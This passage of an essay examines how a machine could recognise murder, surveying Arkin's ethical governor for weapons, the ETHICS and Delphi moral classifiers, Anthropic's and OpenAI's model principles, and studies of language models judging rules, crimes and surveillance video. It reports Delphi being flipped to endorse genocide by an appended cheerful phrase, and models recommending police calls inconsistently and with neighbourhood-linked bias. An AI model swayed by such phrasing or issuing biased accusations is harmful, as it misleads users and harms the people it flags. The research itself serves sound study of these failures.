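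The rule it found was that the worker should challenge the refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or forgo a large benefit. The ethicists agreed with the rule's answers in the other 14 kinds of case.

Anyone can read and criticise the resulting rule, which is an advantage over most learned systems. But people did the difficult part when they decided how autonomous a refusal was and gave it a number. A program for murder would likewise need somebody to score how threatening a gunman's victim had been, and it would need far more than three duties and 18 kinds of case.

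### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to do for the laws of war what Sadri had done for the British Nationality Act. According to Communications of the ACM, he proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006, and the army backed it for three years. He and his students designed an *ethical governor*, software that checks a weapon's proposed attack before the weapon carries it out. Just Security's *Ronald C. Arkin*, a review of his 2009 book, describes it as one of four designs. Another prevents the robot from selecting a forbidden action, and a third revises the robot's constraints after it has acted.

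The prototype worked as follows:

1. The robot's ordinary controller proposes an attack. In the demonstrations, it proposed one against every enemy it identified.
2. The perception system assigns the target to a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, with a degree of certainty. Commanders set the certainty the mission requires.
3. The governor turns this and other data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" and "the target is near a cultural landmark".
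4. It checks the statements against a list of prohibitions. If even one applies, it blocks the attack.
5. It then looks for an obligation, meaning an order that requires an attack on this kind of target. Without one, the robot holds its fire even if nothing forbids the attack.
6. Finally, it compares weapons and release positions to find the combination that destroys the target with the least other damage. A table sets how much damage to bystanders and buildings is acceptable at each of five levels of military importance. If every option exceeds the limit, the robot doesn't fire.

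Arkin's team tried this on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral inside a kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because the prohibition on damaging cultural property covered the cemetery. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a place to drop a 500-pound bomb where it would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, a risk the table allowed.

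A gap in the governor's rules is less dangerous than a gap in a watchbird's definition of murder. The governor can only block attacks, and it lets one through only when there is a positive reason to, so a missing order leaves the robot idle. A watchbird attacks whatever fits its definition, so careless wording can add victims. The governor's designers also required two people's permission to change the prohibitions taken from the laws of war, whereas the watchbirds changed their own definition.

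The main objection concerns the second step, because the logic begins only after something has classified the mourners as soldiers. Arkin's team acknowledged assuming that a robot could do this accurately in the confusion of war. Under the laws of war, a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a soldier who surrenders gains it. A man with a rifle may be a fighter or a farmer guarding his goats. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey has long argued that the law contains no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. The blog post *Robot warriors to get guide to ethics* (2009) noted that Arkin was considering places with no civilians, unlike the unconventional wars that robots would probably fight in.

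So applying the word "combatant" requires the judgment that the governor was meant to supply. The term "good character" posed a similar problem for the nationality program, but there a human official made the judgment.

Arkin's defenders can reply that soldiers make terrible mistakes about who is a combatant, often when they are frightened or angry. They can also point to the hospital and the cemetery, where the governor needed little judgment because people had marked the protected sites in advance. Arkin told Robohub that the logic needn't be deep because the laws are so explicit in many cases.

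This reply also works for some of a watchbird's errors. Engineers could load a map of slaughterhouses, prisons and operating theatres so that the machine would leave the people there alone, but it would then also ignore a murder in a hospital. No map can mark killings in self-defence, because nobody knows where they will happen. Communications of the ACM doubted whether the Defense Department would ever use Arkin's system, though he later adapted the governor for health care.

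### ETHICS and Delphi

Machine learning offered a way to avoid defining words like "combatant". If people can recognise wrongdoing without being able to define it, perhaps a program can learn to recognise it from their judgments.

In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published an early large test of this, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Their dataset, ETHICS, contains more than 130,000 short examples about justice, duties, virtues, wellbeing and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, the program classifies descriptions of what someone did as clearly wrong or not. Many examples come in pairs that differ by a few words, so the program can't succeed just by reacting to a word like "kill".

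RoBERTa-large, one of the better models of the time, got about 90 per cent of the ordinary commonsense cases right. It got about 63 per cent on a harder set, which the researchers had selected because such models tended to fail on it. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers also left out cases on which people disagreed, which was sensible for a first test but excludes cases such as the conjoined twins.

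A year later, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model that gives a brief verdict on any situation a user types in. Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. They reported that human raters accepted 92.1 per cent of its answers, compared with 52.3 per cent for GPT-3, a larger general model without that training. Delphi's answers could vary with context. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child acceptable, and killing a bear to please your child wrong.

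When the institute put Delphi online, the public quickly found that adding a cheerful phrase to the end of a question could reverse its verdict. For example, its verdict on whether to commit genocide if it made everybody happy was that you should.

This weakness matters a great deal for a machine that looks for murder. "A man cuts open a stranger's chest" and "a surgeon begins a heart operation" can describe the same event, and the choice between them nearly decides the case. Delphi's users supplied the description, but a watchbird would have to generate its own.

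Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the whole project in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, which appeared within weeks of Delphi. They argued that a model trained this way learns roughly what its annotators would say on average, and that such an average describes people's opinions but is not a moral argument. They also objected that Delphi judged actions with almost none of the context a moral judgment needs, and that answering in the form "it's wrong" made one group's views look like general advice.

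The Delphi team accepted part of this. Their 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describes the model as predicting the moral judgments of US participants. The team acknowledges that Delphi has limited cultural awareness and many social biases. They also report experiments that combine the learned model with explicit moral constraints, an idea they took from the philosopher John Rawls. This combination is close to the one Wallach and Allen recommended 16 years earlier.

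Talat's objection has less force against a watchbird than against a moral adviser. Someone who builds a machine to enforce a country's murder law might be satisfied with an accurate prediction of what a jury there would decide. But Delphi's annotators were reacting to a line or two of text, with no evidence and no instructions from a judge, rather than predicting a jury's verdict.

ETHICS and Delphi are now mainly of historical interest, because language models have improved enormously since. Some of the weaknesses lasted for a while, however. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) collects studies from 2023 and 2024 in which slightly rewording a question or translating it into another language led models to give contradictory moral verdicts.

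### Principles written for a language model

A language model can read a definition of murder together with the reasons for it, which neither the governor nor Delphi could do. The companies that make these models already guide the models' behaviour with long public documents in ordinary English. These documents cover far more than violence, but writing them required the same choice between rules and judgment that a watchbird's designer would face.

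Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method called *constitutional AI* in 2022. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers using short written principles, then trained on its own comparisons of which answers followed them better. The current constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is much longer and explains the choice between rules and judgment. Clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to identify and make it harder for people to manipulate the model. But rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose. Good judgment adapts better but is less predictable and harder to test.

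Askell and colleagues generally favour judgment, partly because training a model to follow a narrow rule can change its behaviour more broadly. Suppose developers teach a model always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this doesn't help the person. The model might learn only that rule, but it might also learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to, which could affect everything it does. Unexplained rules are therefore riskier in a learning system than they were in Arkin's governor, where a rule about cemeteries would not have changed how the system handled anything else.

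They still keep a few absolute rules, which they call hard constraints. One is that Claude should never give significant help with a bioweapons attack, according to Anthropic. Askell and colleagues think firm rules make most sense in three circumstances:

- when errors are very costly
- when the model's judgment may not be reliable enough
- when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate it

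A watchbird probably meets all three conditions. Its shocks can kill, its designers have no long record of its judgment, and a murderer who knew that it spared surgeons could dress as one. Anthropic's reasoning therefore implies that such a machine should have at least some fixed limits on what it does, even if it uses judgment to recognise murder.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, first published in 2024 and explained in the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Each instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level prevails when instructions conflict. Hard rules cover matters such as catastrophic risks and physical harm, and neither users nor developers who build on the model can override them. Defaults apply until someone asks for something else. For grey areas, the Model Spec lists considerations to balance and gives short examples of good and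 bad answers, most of them close to a difficult boundary. Asimov's laws were also ranked, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz restated them as a ranked list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* to compare them with OpenAI's first version.

OpenAI also considered whether a sufficiently intelligent model would need only an instruction such as "be helpful and safe". It argued that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but can't settle which values should take priority when they conflict. With only that instruction, the model would decide the boundaries alone, and people would have no text to debate. OpenAI added that a model rarely has a full view of a user's situation, and that specific guidance makes its behaviour more consistent across similar requests.

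These arguments apply well to murder. "Stop wrongful killings" is as short as "be helpful and safe", and a more intelligent watchbird would still have to decide whether executions are wrongful. If the designers write "leave lawful executions alone", opponents of capital punishment can at least see the choice and object to it.

### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the reason is that as models become more capable and take more consequential actions, they have to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret instructions. They need this understanding to use good judgment in situations that the instructions don't cover.

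The revision also removed much of the detailed guidance, mostly on style, where a mistake does little harm. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the form of an answer should adapt to each person's language, culture and preferences. OpenAI kept the firm safety boundaries, where a mistake could be serious. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes that the model should also still approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective.

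In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz found the new version similar in philosophy and practice to the old one. He thinks it still consists of rules of action, unlike Claude's constitution, which emphasizes character. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A definition of murder would have the same flaw if its many examples covered hired killers but not cases like the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment from Anthony Bland.

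Mowshowitz also quotes a passage that describes two opposite failures. One is to follow instructions only literally. The other is to decide privately what someone "really" wants, which replaces their judgment with the model's. The watchbirds took "living organism" literally when they attacked the slaughterman, and they went beyond anything the engineers wrote when they decided that a car was alive.

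OpenAI's remedy is for the model to state its assumptions and check them with the user. In Infobae's example, a model helping someone compare job offers may use a preference the person mentioned earlier, such as regular hours, if it says so and lets them correct it. This is good advice for a conversation, but a watchbird about to shock a man who is raising a knife has no time to check its assumptions with anyone.

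A written document also doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised text. Some limits also apply to customers rather than to the model. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has prohibited using Claude to recommend whom the police should investigate or charge, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. A police force that used Claude to produce a watchbird's list of suspects would break that rule, however well Claude understood murder.

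### Guide dogs and parrots

Designers who rely on a language model to interpret their words need evidence that it does so sensibly. The watchbirds' early errors came from following a rule's wording when it conflicted with the rule's purpose, and researchers have tested language models on this kind of conflict.

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave people and models short stories about four rules, one of which bans vehicles from a park. Another bans dogs from a restaurant to prevent disturbance. Each rule has four versions of the story, and condition two of the watchbirds' definition produces similar cases:

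| Who enters the restaurant | Breaks the wording | Defeats the purpose | Similar case for a watchbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with an unruly dog | Yes | Yes | Hired killer |
| Blind man with a guide dog | Yes | No | Surgeon |
| Man with a badly behaved monkey | No | Yes | Jailer starving a prisoner |
| Colleagues having dinner | No | No | Shopper buying bread |

The researchers analysed answers from 115 people and ran each of four models 240 times. Half of the participants and runs received stories that were already on the internet. The other half received new stories that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended, such as one with a squawking parrot in place of the monkey. The wording and the purpose both affected the verdicts of the people and every model, even on the new stories, so the models weren't simply repeating published answers. Surprisingly, the people and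 all four models gave slightly less weight to the wording in the new stories.

In a second experiment, the researchers used newer but fairly small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, varied the instructions, and reversed the answer scale. The median correlation between the models' average verdicts and people's was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern, and the lowest was 0.78. This match is much closer than the early models' trouble with rewording would suggest, although changing the instructions still had some effect.

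A model that agrees closely with people might still flag the surgeon, because people also give a lot of weight to wording. In an earlier experiment that Nunes and colleagues reused, people who had to wait 15 seconds before answering were about 66 percentage points more likely to call something a violation if it broke the rule's wording, but only about 24 points more likely if it defeated the rule's purpose. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, was stricter than people about cases like the guide dog. It classed 89 per cent of them as violations when its instructions mentioned a four-second limit, and 98 per cent when they mentioned a 15-second wait.

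This may be less alarming than it looks. The question was whether someone broke the rule, and a sensible waiter could agree that a guide dog breaks it and still show the blind man to his table. A watchbird's designer should therefore ask the model whether anyone ought to intervene. An excellent score at identifying broken rules wouldn't establish that the model can answer that question.

The models' answers also varied less than people's. On a seven-point scale, the standard deviation was about 1.2 for people and 0.6 for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. A dozen copies of the same model would probably agree with one another more than a dozen jurors would, but their unanimity would be weaker evidence that they were right.

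### Jurors, judges and intention

Studies of other legal concepts suggest that models often reason more like the public than like judges. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) compared eight models with lay people and legal professionals on a contract with hidden fees. All eight reproduced the lay pattern of answers, that the fees were unfair and the customer only partly consented, but a court would enforce the contract anyway. Most models' answers were closer to the lay people's than to the legal professionals'.

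That is encouraging for the parts of murder law that English courts leave to a jury, such as whether an injury is really serious, but less so for technical parts such as oblique intent, where a judge has to stop jurors from relying on a word's everyday meaning.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) used models as simulated jurors choosing a charge, and compared them with 12 Americans without legal training. On 25 cases, the people tended to choose more serious charges after reading the defendant's statement, and the models showed a similar tendency. The researchers offered this small comparison to support the claim that the models and people reason similarly, not to measure how juries behave.

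In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges. They gave it an appeal in a war crimes case that the judges had decided in an earlier experiment, varying how sympathetic the defendant was and how well the lower court's decision fit precedent. The judges responded to sympathy, but GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, as law students had. They tried to prompt GPT-4o to behave more like the judges, but failed.

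Which of them did better is debatable. Many people would want a watchbird to ignore how likeable a gunman is, but sympathy can also help a judge notice that applying a rule would be unjust, as it apparently did for juries trying mothers who had killed their newborn babies. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently.

Intention raises a further problem because people's judgments about it can depend on whether the outcome is good or bad. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who starts a profitable programme without caring about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent of people thought the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, only 23 per cent thought he had helped it intentionally, although his state of mind was the same in both stories. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through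 Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) investigated this asymmetry in language models and traced it to a small set of layers.

A machine that learned "intention" from ordinary speech could therefore infer it partly from how bad the result was. In a murder case, the result is always a death, so the machine might find intention too easily. The test in *Woollin* guards against this because it depends on what the defendant foresaw. A designer who wants the legal concept would do better to write that test into the instructions than to rely on the word "intention" alone.

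All of these studies give the model a finished story. The text states that the man is blind, that the dog is his guide dog and that the chairman doesn't care about the environment. A watchbird would have to discover such facts before it could apply any of the concepts.

### Borrowing from courts

Some researchers want AI developers to draw on lawyers' centuries of experience with written rules that fail to settle a case. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) defines *legal alignment* as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. On this view, the law can help specify how a system should behave, and legal methods can help apply that specification in a new situation.

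*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that law and AI alignment have a similar structure, so techniques from one may work in the other. It favours a mixed approach that uses both the strengths and the limits of language to be precise but flexible. It also discusses a 2001 article in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that computers of the time couldn't reason about law, because they could find similar cases but couldn't work out which principle made the similarity matter. Sunstein accepted that this might change, and language models can now at least argue about such principles.

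For murder, a mixed approach might give the model the legal definition, the reasons for each element and a set of decided cases. The definition alone wouldn't help it distinguish Lord Goff's doctor, who switches off life support, from an intruder who does the same, but the judgment in *Bland* would if the model also knew which of them it was observing. OpenAI similarly compares the Model Spec to a written constitution that needs case law to deal with unforeseen problems.

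Appeals also correct judges who read a law in an eccentric way. Luxi He and colleagues point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI developers have no comparable safeguard when a model interprets an ambiguous principle. They tested two substitutes on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. The first rewrote rules that a panel of models disagreed about, much as a legislature might amend an unclear statute. The second gave the models instructions on how to read rules, like the interpretive principles judges use. Both made the panel's verdicts significantly more consistent.

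A watchbird's designer could use the first method before any machine flies. The panel would probably disagree about whether stirring arsenic into tea is "an act of violence", and the engineers could then fix the wording. But the method only detects wording that people interpret differently. If everyone on the panel agreed that a cow is a living organism, as they might, the method would not reveal that the watchbird would shock a slaughterman.

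## Labelling examples and testing the result

Comparing models with one another can't reveal a mistake they all share, so the designer also needs a collection of cases, each with a *label*, the answer people have decided is correct. Engineers can use some to train or instruct the machine and hold back the rest to test it.

Somebody has to write the labels, and what they write depends surprisingly heavily on the question they answer.

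### Asking about features or about the rule

The legal elements of murder suggest a cheap way to label scenes. Annotators can answer simple questions about each scene, such as whether someone died and whether another person meant to hurt them. A program can then combine the answers, so nobody has to decide whether the scene shows a murder.

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tried this method on much milder rules. They wrote a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for a block of flats and guidelines for online comments. Each listed three features, and any one of them was a violation. A dog broke the pet code if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

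For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled each one under each of two methods. In the first method, people who had not seen the rule said whether each feature was present, and the researchers worked out from their answers whether the item broke the rule. In the second, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then chose the features that justified their answer.

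The first method produced more violations than the second under all four codes, though the two ought to agree. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The methods gave significantly different results for 37.8 per cent of the meals, and for 63.3 per cent of those whose features people already disagreed about.

The first group's lack of context doesn't seem to explain the gap. A skirt that looks normal at a party may look short in an office, but the gap remained when the researchers described the setting and still asked only about features. Whether people gave their verdict before or after judging the features also made little difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Wrongly saying that a dog breaks the pet code may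 harm its owner, which makes it a more serious mistake than wrongly describing the dog as large.

Models trained on the feature labels reproduced the labels' strictness. They were more likely than models trained on direct verdicts to report violations where people who had read the rule saw none. Training on feature labels reduced accuracy about as much as removing 50 to 95 per cent of the training data.

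The gap might be smaller on ordinary material, because the researchers chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present. It is also hard to predict for murder, which always depends on a person's state of mind, because the researchers deliberately left out features that do. Some facts also count in a killer's favour, so if people who judge only the facts are quick to say the victim looked threatening, the program will find too much self-defence and too few murders.

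A designer who wants to predict a jury's verdict should therefore show people the legal definition and ask for the verdict directly, much as the labellers for ETHICS judged whether everyday acts were wrong. Asking about each element afterwards is still useful, because the answers help locate the source of a mistake. The order may matter more in a murder case than it did for dogs. Balagopalan and colleagues cite an older experiment in which jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they first estimated the probability that he had committed the act.

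### Is it a crime, and should someone call the police?

A watchbird acts on its verdicts, so a test also has to cover the machine's recommendations. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) found in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* that models' recommendations were often inconsistent with their answers about the facts.

The researchers used 928 short videos from Amazon's Ring home cameras, which residents of the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas had shared online in 2019. Paid annotators recorded what the person in each video was doing. The researchers counted thefts and break-ins as crimes, and these made up 39.4 per cent of the videos. In the others, someone waited at the door, left straight away or talked to the resident.

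The researchers showed GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to 10 frames from each video. In separate prompts, they asked whether a crime was happening and whether the police should be called, repeating each question three times. The table shows how often each model answered "yes".

| Question and videos | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime happening? All videos | 0.5% | 0% | 12.3% |
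| Call the police? All videos | 20% | 46% | 44% |
| Call the police? Videos with a crime | 39% | 58% | 47% |
| Call the police? Videos without a crime | 11.9% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

GPT-4's figures leave out its refusals, and it refused the police question about four times in five. Gemini rarely denied that there was a crime, but gave an ambiguous answer about 90 per cent of the time.

Claude recommended calling the police almost as often for harmless visits as for crimes. If residents had followed every recommendation to call, about 41 per cent of their calls would have concerned a crime, compared with 39.4 per cent if they had picked videos at random.

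In one video, a person stands at a door looking through some papers. The annotators saw a visitor waiting for someone to come to the door. GPT-4 answered that no crime was happening, but when asked whether to call the police, it answered "yes", on the grounds that the person was lingering suspiciously and might be stealing mail.

The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a resident can sensibly call the police before a crime has happened. Jain and colleagues doubt that residents would call the police in around 40 per cent of harmless cases, but they didn't ask any residents. Their crime label is also questionable, because it came from questions about what the person did, and questions of that kind produced too many violations in Balagopalan's experiment. Trying to open a door counted as a break-in, for instance, so the true share of crimes may be below 39.4 per cent.

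The models also disagreed with one another. GPT-4 and Gemini gave different kinds of answer to the police question for 30.4 per cent of the videos on which they were compared, Gemini and Claude for 65.4 per cent, and GPT-4 and Claude for 76.8 per cent. When the researchers repeated the question to the same model, its answers differed less than 10 per cent of the time. A designer who tested only one model and took its consistency as a sign of good judgment would have missed these disagreements.

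Jain and colleagues ran a regression to find out how the recommendations depended on the activity, the time of day, the person's gender and skin tone, and facts about the neighbourhood. Together these explained 37 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's answers, 25 per cent in Gemini's and 10 per cent in Claude's. Night-time raised the chance of a "yes" by 33 to 48 percentage points. The researchers consider it arbitrary that so much else affects the decision. But some of the unexplained variation may be reasonable, because the regression didn't include clothing, facial expressions or objects such as tools. A linear regression also often explains little of the variation in yes-or-no answers.

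The neighbourhood seemed to affect the models' recommendations, although the prompts didn't mention it. With other factors held constant, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police where more of the residents were white. Claude showed no significant effect. Gemini's result is hard to interpret because its unadjusted rates show the opposite pattern. When a video showed a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police 64.7 per cent of the time in majority-white areas and 51.8 per cent elsewhere. Darker skin didn't significantly raise any model's rate, so a test that looked only for skin-tone bias would have found little wrong.

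### Newer models and surveillance video

Those models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. More recent tests found that wording and definitions still strongly affected the answers of the models they covered. But these tests used different questions, so they don't show whether models' answers about crime and the police are now consistent with each other.

In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, whether short surveillance clips showed abnormal behaviour. With one version of the question, it caught only 4 per cent of the abnormal three-second clips in one dataset. When the researchers added a list of the events that counted as abnormal, it caught 53 per cent, although the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 100 to 81 per cent. The model could evidently detect many of the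 events but needed to be told which ones to look for. With the same list added to a longer version of the question, meant to be equivalent, it caught only 9 per cent.

*VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) asked four small open models one question about each type of crime, in three wordings. On 5,909 frames that people had checked, the false-positive rates ran from 6 to 82 per cent. The most cautious model, Qwen2.5-VL, detected the crime in only a quarter of the frames where people could recognise it, and on average it raised no alarm in 77 per cent of the shooting videos. Another model, LLaVA, answered "uncertain" for 80 per cent of the checked frames under one wording. Giving a model examples isn't a simple remedy, because in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) examples raised accuracy on average but tended to produce more false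 positives.

*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests larger models on warning about accidents, not crimes. Gemini 3.1 Pro warned of danger in 93.6 per cent of the risky videos, but its first warning came at the right time and named the right danger in only 20.0 per cent, the best result among 13 models. Claude Opus 4.7 raised at least one false alarm in 22.7 per cent of safe home and surveillance clips and in 81.9 per cent of safe driving clips. These were easy cases, because the safe set excluded any clip with even a slight hazard. A watchbird would also have to recognise harmless acts that look violent, such as a surgeon cutting into a patient.

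Some tests group crime with behaviour that may be legal. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) includes a "Crime Alert" task that covers criminal or suspicious behaviour. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a prompt about "deviant, abnormal, or criminal behavior". Walking backwards down the street is abnormal but not criminal, so a high score on that prompt wouldn't show that a model can recognise crime, let alone murder.

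### A surgeon and an attacker

A test for murder can start with pairs of cases that differ in one element. One precedent is Moral Stories, a dataset that *AI for identifying social norm violation* uses to test models. Each story has a norm, a situation and an intention, followed by one action that respects the norm and another that breaks it.

It is better to give a watchbird examples in which the man, the blade and the result stay the same. With a more obvious pair, such as a surgeon holding a blade over someone in an operating theatre and an attacker doing the same in an alley, the machine can get both right just by recognising the setting. In each case below, a qualified surgeon cuts an unconscious woman, and she dies of the wound.

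| Place | What he is trying to do | Is it murder? | Should a watchbird stop him before he cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating theatre | Remove a tumour | No | No |
| Operating theatre | Kill her for an inheritance | Yes | Yes |
| Roadside after a crash | Open her airway | No | No |
| Roadside after a crash | Kill her for an inheritance | Yes | Yes |

A machine that never stops anyone in an operating theatre and stops anyone with a blade at the roadside gets two of the four cases right. So does a machine that stops everyone with a blade. If the designer awards a point only when a machine gets both cases at the same place right, neither machine scores any points.

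Even this pair doesn't isolate one element perfectly, because the surgeon's intention also affects whether the cut is lawful. The test also works only because the text states his intention. On film, the two operations could look identical until the woman died, and no machine could tell them apart. The designer should include some pairs like that, with "cannot tell" as the correct answer to both. A machine that confidently clears one surgeon and accuses the other must be reacting to something irrelevant.

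Each legal exception needs its own cases, including near misses where the exception does not apply. For self-defence, one man might shoot an attacker who is running at him with a knife, while another shoots an attacker who has dropped the knife and fled. For medical treatment, the cases could include Lord Goff's example of a doctor and an intruder who both switch off a patient's life support. Each group of cases needs a separate score. If 10 of 1,000 cases involve surgeons, a system that misjudges all 10 and gets the rest right still scores 99 per cent overall.

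Results from small groups are also weak evidence. A machine that gets 10 out of 10 surgeons right could still have a true error rate as high as about 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Getting 300 out of 300 right lowers that limit to about 1 per cent, provided the cases resemble the operations the machine will encounter in use. Field trials of cameras separately test whether they do.

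Every case should also appear in several wordings that state the same facts, so that the designer can count how often the verdict changes. Delphi would have failed this check, since a cheerful phrase could reverse its answer. The designer should also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the neighbourhood, which is easy in a written story but harder in video. Jain and colleagues point out that a neighbourhood's racial make-up goes together with income, house prices and much else, so an engineer can't simply change one without the others. Filming the same actors in several streets would at least keep their behaviour constant.

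Finally, the designer should ask for the verdict and the recommended action in separate conversations, and mark each against its own label. The two labels usually match, as they do for the four surgeons, but they can differ. Lord Justice Ward's six-year-old who is shooting children in a playground is not committing murder, yet someone should stop him. A man standing over a person he killed an hour ago has committed murder, but the watchbird is too late to prevent it. Requiring the two answers to match would penalise a machine for getting these cases right. The designer should instead look for recommendations that the stated facts don't support, such as calling the police about a visitor with some papers.

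It also helps to ask the model for its reason. In the accident tests, even when a model's first warning came at the right time, it named the wrong danger about 43 per cent of the time on average. A watchbird that stops an attacker because of his coat can't be relied on to stop other attackers.

### Cases on which people disagree

These scores are valid only if the labels are correct, but people often disagree about them. Two annotators weren't enough for 40 per cent of the doorbell videos, so Jain and colleagues brought in a third and used the majority's answer. They kept only videos on which annotators agreed about the person and the activity. This gives cleaner labels, but it removes the cases where a watchbird's judgment would matter most.

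The opposite approach can mislead too. *SmartHome-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,203 clips from home cameras and marked a clip "vague abnormal" if annotators couldn't agree whether it was abnormal. It then scored those clips as abnormal, so a model that called one normal was marked wrong, even though some annotators might have said the same.

Disagreement among people limits how often any machine can match their judgments. Suppose everyone agrees on half the cases and people split 70 to 30 on the rest. A machine that always gives the majority's answer will agree with a randomly chosen person 85 per cent of the time, which is the average of 100 and 70. No machine could do better with one answer per case. If the designer marks the machine against the majority's answers, though, it scores 100 per cent, which doesn't reflect that on half the cases three people in ten would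 reject its verdict.

It is therefore better to collect many labels for each case, as Balagopalan and colleagues did, and to publish how the labellers split beside the score. The labellers should also come from the place where the machine will operate. Balagopalan's were all in the United States or Canada, and their idea of reasonable force might not match an English jury's.

The courts have already settled some disputed cases of murder. A designer who wants the legal concept should label the withdrawal of Anthony Bland's treatment "not murder", even if most people in a survey disagree. The conjoined twins' case has a settled outcome but no agreed reason, so the designer can check the machine's verdict but not its reasoning. Where the law leaves a question to the jury, such as whether an injury is really serious, there may be no single correct label. If people split evenly on such a case,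 the machine will agree with half of them whichever answer it gives, so the designer can't use the test to choose which answer to build in.

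## Detecting what a camera can see, and counting the false alarms

A written test case can state that a surgeon means to kill his patient, but a camera records only a man cutting. The image can show, at best, some of the legal elements of murder: a human victim, an injury and perhaps its cause. It can't show intention or unlawfulness, so a designer who connects a definition of murder to a camera has to replace much of the definition with proxies, such as the outline of a gun, a person lying on the ground or a crowd that suddenly scatters.

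Theft is a simpler example of the same problem. Software used in some French shops looks for behaviour such as slipping a product into a bag, according to AFP's *L'Assemblée approuve les caméras algorithmiques dans les commerces contre le vol*. Honest customers who bring their own bags make the same movement, but they intend to pay. The shop can check that at the till a few minutes later, whereas a machine meant to prevent murder has to act before anyone is killed.

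### What a crime dataset labels

Engineers can list visible signs or train software on example videos. *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2018) introduced UCF-Crime, a widely used dataset of 1,900 surveillance videos totaling 128 hours. Half show ordinary activity and half contain something unusual. According to *Video Anomaly Detection in 10 Years* (2024), ten trained annotators found the videos by searching sites such as YouTube and LiveLeak in several languages. A video's category therefore probably depends partly on how its uploader described it.

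The 13 categories are abuse, arrest, arson, assault, burglary, explosion, fighting, road accident, robbery, shooting, shoplifting, stealing and vandalism. Murder isn't one of them. An arrest is usually lawful, and most road accidents involve no intention to hurt anyone. "Shooting" covers both a murder and a shot fired in self-defence. *Anomaly Recognition from surveillance videos using 3D Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the categories also overlap, since most of the videos contain more than one. A guard would want to know about all of these events, but software that learned the categories perfectly still couldn't tell a crime from a lawful act.

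Marking the start and end of every event takes a lot of work, so the training labels show only whether a video contains an anomaly somewhere. The 2018 method cuts each video into short segments and scores each one. Training pushes the highest score in an anomalous video above the highest score in a normal one. It also favours scores that are mostly low and change smoothly, because real incidents tend to be brief and continuous. The labels don't identify which segment contains the crime or what makes it a crime, so the software could learn to give high scores to running, for example, if people run more often in the anomalous videos.

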